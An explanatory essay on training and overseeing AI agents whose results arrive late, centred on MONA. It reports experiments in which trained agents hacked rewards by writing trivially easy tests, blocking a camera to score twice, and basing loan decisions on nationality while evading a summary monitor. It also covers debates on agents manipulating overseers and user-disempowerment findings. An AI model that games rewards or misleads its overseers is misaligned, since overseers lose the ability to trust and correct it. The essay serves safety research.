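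Suppose the research agent first chooses how to measure progress and then does the research. The overseer scores a demanding measure at 0.6 and a lenient one at 0.5. Later, the research scores 0.5 on the demanding measure and 0.9 on the lenient one. Under ordinary training with γ = 1, choosing the demanding measure earns a total of 1.1 and choosing the lenient one earns 1.4, so the agent learns to choose the lenient one. Under MONA, the choice earns only the overseer's initial score, so the agent learns to choose the demanding one. The overseer only needs to find the lenient measure slightly less sensible and doesn't need to know that it would inflate later scores. If the overseer had preferred the lenient measure, the agent would have learned to choose it under MONA too.

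Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the situation its action leads to and the reward and approval for that action. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. The proof also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may find a multi-step hack by accident or have learned the habit in earlier training.

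### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The first experiment imitates a developer who can't check an AI system's work without the system's help. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests that a correct solution should pass. Another language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but it isn't told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. The first model then writes a program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes.

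Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but very easy. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gives the example of a problem about counting items in a list. The model might test only the empty list, where the answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. Across ten training runs, the measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on thorough tests the model had never seen. MONA used the same feedback and got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the unseen tests. A developer who compared only the measured rewards would have picked the worse system.

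The result depends partly on the rater. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't also write easy tests, if easy tests are correct. Lindner replied that the rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers such a preference realistic, because a person who can't judge tests perfectly would still find ten near-identical ones odd. But this means that MONA needs either an overseer who at least slightly prefers the desired behavior or an agent with no initial tendency to prepare a hack.

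MONA also does nothing about cheating within the second step. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty for long programs. They argue that this kind of cheating is easier to spot because everything that matters is in one piece of work.

The second experiment varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. An agent moves around a small grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. The intended solution earns 0.94 if it takes 6 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns 1.80 if it takes 20. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 moves, and episodes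 last at most 50, so the hack earns more whenever the agent has time to complete it.

Farquhar and colleagues set the approval by calculating how well each position would turn out for an agent that behaved as intended, then adding random noise to imitate a poor forecaster. They also varied the training horizon, the number of steps over which the agent learned to maximize reward, from one step, which is MONA, to the whole episode. Without noise, the one-step agent did the task properly, while agents trained with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. As the noise increased, the one-step agent failed more often, and training a competent agent required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

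This is encouraging for overseers with imperfect forecasts, but the noise was random. An overseer with a measurability bias errs in the same direction every time, and a one-step agent would learn those errors. The researchers could also find the right horizon because they knew what the hack was. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the safe horizon got longer. A funder wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

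*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculated approval with approval that a program learned from examples. The table compares the resulting agents with the original ones.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

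The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team had released, so they confirm the team's account but don't test it on new data. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The learned approval also had an advantage that a real overseer would lack, because one of the two classifiers that produced it had learned to recognise hacking from examples. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognise hacking.

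### When the approval contains the outcome

In the third experiment, a language model summarises an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues biased the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A rewarded decision scores 1 and any other scores −1, so the highest possible average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

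Agents trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4, although a monitor that read every summary almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agents' performance dropped sharply, so their decisions depended on nationality. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on their performance.

The researchers then kept the one-step training but changed the source of the approval. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which training no longer changed, and used the score of its decision as the approval. Reward hacking returned, and nationality again affected the decisions. The agent could still learn which summaries led the copy to the rewarded decision, even though the copy could not learn to cooperate with it. One-step training therefore did not prevent reward hacking when the approval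 was based on the outcome.

*MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that one run accidentally rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were almost the same. The monitor's penalty therefore doesn't explain why the summaries avoided nationality, and the team suspects that the model's earlier safety training does. The result about outcome-based approval still holds, because that comparison changed only the source of the approval.

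This experiment deliberately used a bad outcome measure, which rewarded decisions that people would have called discriminatory. If the measure had rewarded only fair decisions, basing the approval on it would have done no harm. Rewarding observed outcomes makes an overseer easier to fool when the measured outcome can differ from what people want, the agent can widen that difference, and the overseer doesn't notice. The shopping chatbot didn't meet the second condition because it had no way to widen the difference.

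According to the follow-up post, the incentive for multi-step hacking returns if an overseer uses a highly accurate simulator or prediction market to see the future and then rates what it shows. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only the high price and reward the summary.

Better forecasters can make this problem worse. Suppose an agent's plan for the cancer programme has a 0.8 chance of winning the 2036 panel's approval, mainly because of how it selects the measurements, but only a 0.3 chance of leading to a useful treatment. An unaided overseer who finds the plan unremarkable gives it 0.5. With a forecaster trained to predict panel verdicts, the overseer gives it 0.8 and so judges the plan less accurately than before. An overseer who also understood why the panel would approve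 would give it 0.3. Filan makes the same point in the interview, saying that the most dangerous overseer is one who can tell that a plan will score well but not that it will do so for a bad reason. Lindner thinks that a person working through the consequences alone would rarely be in that position, but agrees that someone relying on a prediction market could be.

A forecaster that learns from events it can't influence may be perfectly honest and still pass on an incentive to manipulate the outcome. Before using its probabilities as a reward, the overseer would need to ask how the predicted success would come about, and withhold approval if nobody could give an acceptable answer.

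### Foresight and hindsight compared

MONA and hindsight simulation protect the overseer from different things.

| | MONA | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | The current step, before its consequences | The agent's advice and a simulated result |
| What the agent can influence | How promising the step looks | The simulated result, if the simulator uses anything the agent wrote or did |
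| Failure it prevents | Early steps that prepare a later evaluation to go well | Persuading the evaluator that things will turn out well |
| Failure that remains | A single step that looks better than it is | A plan that makes the result look better than it is |

Farquhar and colleagues describe the method of Liang and colleagues as a remedy for flattery, a single-step problem, and present the loan experiment as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. For future superhuman systems, they think it would be safer to judge by foresight and to deal with single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving the overseer more help.

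The loan experiment supports the warning about multi-step hacking, but it doesn't directly compare the two methods. No person rated the simulated decisions, and the score was wrong from the start. A human evaluator who saw that applicants of one nationality were always rejected might have suspected a problem. The shopping experiments gave the chatbot no chance to prepare a result in advance. Nobody has tested both methods on a task where an agent can mislead the evaluator now and tamper with what the evaluator will see later, as it could in the cancer programme.

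### Ngo and Shah on who should predict

People already disagreed before the experiments about whether this kind of training is worth its drawbacks. In 2020 Richard Ngo argued against such training in an online exchange with Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper.

Ngo's first objection was that training without later rewards makes the overseer's job much harder. When an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the overseer can wait and base the reward on the reply, and the algorithm assigns credit to the email. Without later rewards, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone answers it. Ngo thought that to train an agent on harder tasks, the overseer would have to foresee every mechanism the agent might use and would probably need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

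Shah agreed that this was a handicap, but replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. If the overseer doesn't do it, he argued, the agent will, and nobody yet knows how to trust the agent to pick the actions that people would consider good. Ngo had already accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must rely on predictions. The two therefore had little to disagree about on the forty-year results of the cancer programme. Their dispute concerned effects that appear within hours or months, which an overseer could wait for but might be wiser not to reward.

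Ngo also doubted that the method made agents safer. He showed that for any approval function M there is an ordinary reward,

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

that makes the same actions optimal over the long run. Here s′ is the situation that follows and a′ ranges over the actions available in it. An agent trained on approval would also benefit from thinking far ahead, since that is how to work out what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. Shah accepted that training one step at a time need not produce an agent that *thinks* one step at a time. His case rested on what happens when the feedback is slightly wrong. A small mistake in a long-run reward can make a disastrous strategy optimal, whereas a small mistake in approval usually can't, because a person would have to approve of the disastrous steps.

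Shah gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each turn of the wheel would not have approved the turns that kept the boat circling. Ngo answered that a person who watched ordinary training that closely would also notice the circling and change the reward. He thinks the serious cases are those in which the overseer wrongly likes the result.

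Shah suggested that the overseer could let the agent finish, look at the whole sequence, and then approve or disapprove of each action. This would recover much of the lost information. Ngo replied that it would also bring back the manipulation. If the agent's first ten actions trick the overseer into thinking that the situation they lead to is wonderful, an overseer who has seen the whole sequence will approve of all ten. This happens whether the algorithm or the overseer assigns credit to the earlier actions. Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the overseer should judge before the agent has taken that many. The rolled-out loan experiment later supported Ngo's argument.

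Ngo went further and argued that an agent could manipulate an overseer even through the overseer's own forecast. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the overseer imagines it in enough detail to predict whether it will sell, that may also be enough detail for the propaganda to work on them. Ngo thought that an overseer whose forecasts were too vague for the propaganda to work would also be unable to train an agent to build a rocket, where the choice of bolts matters months later.

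When Filan put this argument to Lindner, Lindner agreed that manipulation could be the best strategy even under MONA. But he thought training was much less likely to find it, because the overseer would have to approve each step towards it separately, and the early steps of a hack usually look strange. An agent that already planned to deceive its overseer might still succeed, but it wouldn't have learned to do so from this training.

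Much of the dispute is about whether an overseer can judge a step without predicting its consequences. Shah thought it could, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb rather than calculating results. He also expected amplification to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo thought habits would help little in judging strategies nobody had seen before. The MONA experiments give Shah some support, because fairly crude approval prevented hacks that the overseer could not have named. But the tasks with language models had only two steps, and none required the overseer to recognise a good idea that was new to it.

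### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program developed by DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo had learned from the results of games, so it could learn such moves without anyone understanding them. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the overseer would not have seen its value.

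How much performance the agent loses this way depends on the overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the true long-run value of each action under the best possible strategy, MONA finds that strategy. If the approval is instead the value of each action assuming that a particular expert takes over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better, because the expert may recognise a good move without being able to think of it. Lindner says he often sees excellent research proposals he would not have thought of himself.

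Filan, who follows computer Go, questions whether Move 37 is the right example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and the commentators seemed to begin to understand it once they had seen it. Some openings that Go programs discovered would be harder to approve, because a player has to look about ten moves ahead to see why they work. Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would help show how much performance is lost by training on approval in one domain, and Lindner thought a graduate student could do it.

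Go is also unusually well suited to learning from results, because a game ends within hours and the rules determine exactly who won. When the reward is that reliable, a strategy nobody understands is probably a discovery, but with a less reliable reward it may instead be a hack, and the overseer can't tell which. *MONA* advises against using its method on the systems of 2025, whose mistakes it considers limited in their effects, and recommends better monitoring instead.

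In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano warned that refusing designs nobody can follow risks "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". The cancer programme's best step might be an experiment whose purpose no biologist can see, but its results would come too late to train on, with or without MONA. The loss from using MONA is greatest for work whose value shows up within weeks, because developers could have trained on the results instead.

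Developers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps before the overseer judges its work. Lindner recommends choosing the longest period in which the system could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan people couldn't reverse. For a research agent, that might mean reviewing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. He expects amplified oversight to lengthen this period, because a better-equipped overseer can judge larger pieces of work.

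### Mistaking progress for the goal

A forecast that works well in MONA can do serious damage if developers then train an agent to maximize its total over time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain why in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A reward should measure what is good in itself, such as patients getting better, while the long-run value of a situation also includes the good things it is likely to lead to. A clinical trial is expensive and has little worth in itself, but its long-run value is high because a treatment may follow. If some of that value gets into the reward, the agent is rewarded for being in a trial whether or not the trial ever ends.

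The example has three states, which we can illustrate with an agent that develops drugs. Ordinary laboratory work is worth 0 a month and has a 1% chance each month of producing a drug ready for trial. A month of trial is worth −1. The agent can then finish the trial or extend it for another month. If it finishes, the treatment reaches patients the following month, which is worth 100, and ordinary work resumes. Suppose the reward is 95% true reward and 5% long-run value.

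| State | True reward | Long-run value compared with ordinary work | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial | −1 | 97 | 3.9 |
| Treatment reaches patients | 100 | 99 | 100 |

An agent that finishes its trials repeats a cycle of about 102 months, and its true reward averages (100 − 1)/102, or 0.97 a month. Under the mixed reward, the same behaviour averages 1.02 a month, but extending one trial forever earns 3.9. The agent therefore never finishes, and its true reward is −1 a month, the worst possible result. With these figures, the agent stops finishing trials once value makes up slightly more than 2% of the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, is enough to cause this if the final reward is large and the wait for another chance is long.

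They say this is likely when the agent can rarely reach the really good states and can easily stay in a state that is promising but bad in itself. Long-run projects tend to meet both conditions. Success is rare and takes years, but there is nearly always some way to stay close to it.

MONA rewards long-run value but avoids this problem by using the forecast only to choose the next step. During the trial, finishing scores −1 + 99 = 98 and extending scores −1 + 97 = 96, so a one-step agent finishes. If a developer kept the same scores but trained the agent to maximise their sum, the agent would keep extending the trial, because extending earns 96 a month while going through the whole cycle averages about 2.9. The forecasts are perfect in both cases, so the difference comes only from the length of the optimisation.

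A developer could easily make this mistake. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" today typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of the rewards. If raters score each step by how promising it looks, their scores include their estimates of long-run value. Reward models that learn from human comparisons have the same weakness, because people comparing two clips also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the model learns long-run value instead of reward.

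The researchers point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, apparently because people had rated climbing as progress. The theorem about small amounts of confusion covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real learned rewards to mix the two less neatly. But the ladder case shows that the problem can also arise outside a carefully constructed example.

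One remedy is to reward each action by its advantage, which is how it compares with the best action available. In the drug example, finishing the trial then scores 0 and extending it scores about −2, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Ngo's formula instead subtracts the approval available at the next step, which leaves only the true reward. Both remedies rely on accurate forecasts. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

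A developer could also add the monthly change in the overseer's forecast to the true reward. Extending the trial would then earn −1 a month if the forecast stayed the same. But if the agent could make the trial look 2 points more promising every month, extending it would earn 1 a month, slightly more than the 0.97 from finishing.

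## Can an overseer avoid making the long forecast?

So far, the funder has needed a prediction about the next forty years to score the cancer programme this month, whether from the overseer, a trained forecaster or a simulator. Some researchers have proposed scoring something easier to judge instead. An overseer could check how well the agent reasoned, ask whether its action leaves people safe and able to judge the results later, or approve only steps that the funder can undo.

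### Judging the reasoning

Archaeologists estimate when people made the first stone tools without a known answer to check against. They trust their estimates because they can date the sediment around a tool, using iron minerals that preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic field. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, used this example in 2022 to argue for process supervision, or rewarding an AI system for the steps of its work instead of the final result. They recommend it for tasks where outcome data are expensive or impossible to get, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades. Process supervision also leaves the system no outcome measure to game.

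Developers would break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and people would demonstrate or rate each one. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for example, the system would clarify what benefit the user hopes for, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the rest.

An overseer of the cancer programme could reward the agent for finding earlier failed attempts, choosing a fair comparison group of past programmes and doing the statistics correctly. The reward would not depend on the overseer's own estimate of whether the programme will succeed. But the agent's reasoning would still end in such an estimate, and the funder would act on it, so the agent would be making the forecast instead of the overseer.

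Christiano's plan for amplification relies on the same idea. In a December 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture described how this could fail. Suppose an AI supervisor and the people it helps can judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead. The planning system then learns to plan years ahead and recommends something disastrous, and the supervisor approves it.

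Christiano replied that the story left out how the planner learned to look further ahead. It might have learned to reason over a few steps in a way that also works over many. He argued that whatever helped the planner could help the supervisor too, because both can learn from the same data and even share a neural network. He was more concerned that a planner might understand something about a plan's consequences that the supervisor's answers leave out.

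If Christiano is right, the planner cannot easily exploit the supervisor. Both could still be wrong about the next forty years, because neither has learned from outcomes that far ahead.

### Where standards of good reasoning come from

A reviewer who judged only the reasoning behind the heart drugs in the CAST trial would probably have approved them. Doctors discovered the flaw in that reasoning only by counting deaths. If people learn which reasoning to trust by seeing outcomes, process supervision will work best where many outcomes are already known.

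OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step produced better results than feedback on final answers, even when the researchers judged the models by their final answers. But a person can check a step in a maths solution immediately. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that someone who sees only the steps and the final result can test whether a step was right only through its effect on results. If a habit of reasoning raised a research programme's chance of success from 30% to 35%, a funder would need about 700 finished programmes with the habit and 700 without it before the expected gap in success rates was twice its standard error. Labels for each step avoid this wait only if the labeller already knows which steps are right.

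*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step feedback. It also shows that an ideal score for a step is its advantage, which is how much the step improves the expected final result compared with what the agent would usually do. In maths, developers can estimate this by having the agent finish the problem many times from the same point. Estimating it for a step in the cancer programme would require forecasting the next forty years.

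A model can learn to judge reasoning from outcomes. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a small language model examine solutions to maths problems, label each step as right or wrong, and then judge whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only the judgement of the final answer. After training on 3,200 examples, the model's score for finding the first mistake rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, compared with 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct without special training. On tasks carried out by AI agents, the same model's accuracy at finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Agents often fail because they omit an action or gather too little evidence, so no single step is clearly wrong.

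Fan and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain the difference. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the correctness of each step, D the correctness of the final result, and R what the model takes in before it starts reasoning. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about which steps are right. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the result, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that remains after someone knows which steps are right. The last term is small in maths, because correct steps nearly always lead to a correct answer.

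In research it can be large. Suppose half of all proposals rest on sound reasoning and succeed with probability 0.7, while the rest succeed with probability 0.3. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A judge who spots every flaw will still be wrong about the result 30% of the time, so each of the other two terms is 0.88 bits. The bound is then 1 − 0.88 − 0.88 = −0.76. Because it is negative, it guarantees nothing, but it doesn't prove that such learning is impossible. A model can also get better at predicting results while getting worse at judging steps, as one of the weaker models did later in training.

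Process supervision therefore remains useful despite the objection, but its use is limited. Overseers can learn from quick outcomes how to check arithmetic, search thoroughly and notice contradictions, all of which should help with the cancer programme, but those outcomes don't show how often a mechanism found in mouse cells leads to a treatment.

People can also find a process convincing when its result is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Of three experimental displays, the flowchart put the most emphasis on the process, and people using it found the fewest errors. A later design helped people find errors faster but did not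 meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on results can almost always improve whichever metric its developers choose. A commenter on their essay doubted that developers would resist training systems this way. For a research agent, the metric would probably be papers and citations, which would bring back the preference for measurable goals.

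### Leaving the verdict to later people

The overseer might not need to know how the cancer programme ends if the people alive at the time will be safe, well informed and free to change course. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this idea for powerful AI systems. It is mainly about how to train a system to report honestly what it knows when people can't check the answer. People could ask such a system plain questions about a predicted future, such as whether a healthy person on camera is really there or someone has put a picture in front of the lens. They would not have to ask whether the distant future is good. The system would choose an action as follows.

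1. It predicts what each possible action would do to a person over the next 24 hours.
2. The person compares these possible future selves, using plain facts such as whether each one has eaten, and picks the one they would most trust with later decisions. They can also pick somebody else.
3. The system predicts whom that chosen person would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. It takes the action that it expects the last person in the chain to like best.

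Each person makes only a local judgement, and the last one has had time to learn things today's person doesn't know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't expect the system to predict this last person's opinions in detail. It mainly has to keep people safe, gather resources they could use for many purposes, and wait for them to decide. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, and that people will accept AI systems that attend mostly to basic needs in the meantime.

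The proposal is better at ruling out dangerous actions than at choosing between good ones. The cancer programme and the screening campaign would both leave the funder's staff healthy and informed. To rank them, the system would have to predict which one people in the future will be glad was funded, and that depends on whether the research produces a treatment. An overseer who rewarded only keeping options open might prefer to leave the money unspent.

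Small errors in a long chain can also add up. The report accepts this risk and points out that people already run it in ordinary life, because today's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. Forty years of daily handovers make about 14,600 links. If each link had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going permanently wrong, the whole chain would have only a 23% chance of surviving. In practice, people notice and correct some of their mistakes, so fewer errors would be permanent.

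Some errors would be hard to notice. In the report's example, someone watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in between looks wrong. The proposed defence is to consider the other adverts the person could have watched and had no reason to prefer or avoid. If nearly all the versions of the person who watched those adverts would think making paperclips a bad idea, the system should give little weight to the version who likes it.

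The funder could try something similar by giving several panels different but equally honest summaries of the cancer programme. If only the agent's own summary wins approval, its wording has probably influenced the panel more than the research has. But the majority can be wrong. The report gives the example of people who stay sane only in the kind of air they are used to. If most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad, averaging their judgements over all possible atmospheres would favour those they made while mad. The report therefore also favours conditions similar to those people are adapted to, which requires someone to recognise which changes matter.

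The overseer still has to forecast whether people will stay informed and in control. Daily steps make each forecast shorter, but an action taken now may do its damage slowly. The overseer also needs honest answers to the plain questions. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) define this problem precisely using causal diagrams and note that honesty may be especially difficult to train when the questions concern things people can't observe. Checking becomes even harder if someone in the chain hands over to an AI system. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes making further handovers go well as an open-ended task on which people can't effectively check an AI system's work.

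Easy measures of whether people are in control, such as user ratings, can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

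An overseer who treated satisfaction as a sign of control would have favoured these conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer. They also measured mostly the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what a user values or does next. The funder could use a more demanding check, such as planting errors in the agent's reports and seeing whether the panel finds them. A good result this year would not establish whether the panel could still find such errors in 2036.

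### Acting in reversible stages

The funder can also commit in stages rather than to all forty years at once. Suppose a project gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. Committing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A trial that costs 1 and reveals the outcome lets the funder stop the bad projects, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. The funder's initial forecast is no better, but the loss on a bad project falls from 10 to 1.

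A short trial of a forty-year programme gives only an early signal of the outcome. If the programme has a 60% chance of being good and the signal is right 70% of the time, a funder who follows the signal funds a good programme with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If a good programme gains 10, a bad one loses 10 and the trial costs 1, the expected value is 10 × (0.42 − 0.12) − 1 = 2. Funding the programme without a trial has the same expected value, 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2, so the trial gains nothing.

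| How often the early signal is right | Value of running the trial | Value of committing now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 |
| 100% | 5 | 2 |

At 50% the signal is useless, so the funder ignores it and has wasted the cost of the trial. Repeating a weak trial may not be worth the cost either. After one bad result from the 70% trial, a second independent trial would add 0.91 to the project's expected value but cost 1.

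The signal has to be more accurate when failure does more harm. If a failed project lost 30 instead of 10, the funder would do better to reject it than to commit now, and a trial would be worth running only if its signal were right more than 72% of the time. Staging therefore helps only to the extent that early evidence predicts later results. How well it does so varies widely, from job programmes whose early effects predicted later ones well to heart drugs whose early effects were dangerously misleading.

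The funder must also be able to act on the signal. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. Drawing on earlier management research, it treats a staged decision as a real option only if there is a credible right to stop, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful choice to make later. The value of a perfect trial would fall from 5 to 3 if the funder continued with half of the projects the trial had shown to be bad, perhaps because the staff had become attached to them.

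An agent that runs the trial may also influence the signal. In the table, a signal that is right 90% of the time makes the trial worth 4. If the agent chose measurements that made 60% of the bad projects look promising instead of 10%, the value would fall to 2, and the funder would do just as well without the trial. An independent laboratory could take the measurements instead, at some extra cost.

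Somebody must decide in advance which steps the funder can undo. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks for the user's approval before an irreversible action, such as paying for museum tickets. Irreversible steps in research are harder to recognise than a payment. Closing a laboratory after five years saves the rest of its budget, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous method that it has published. The overseer would have to foresee that danger before publication, though this may be much easier than predicting whether the method will lead to a cancer treatment.
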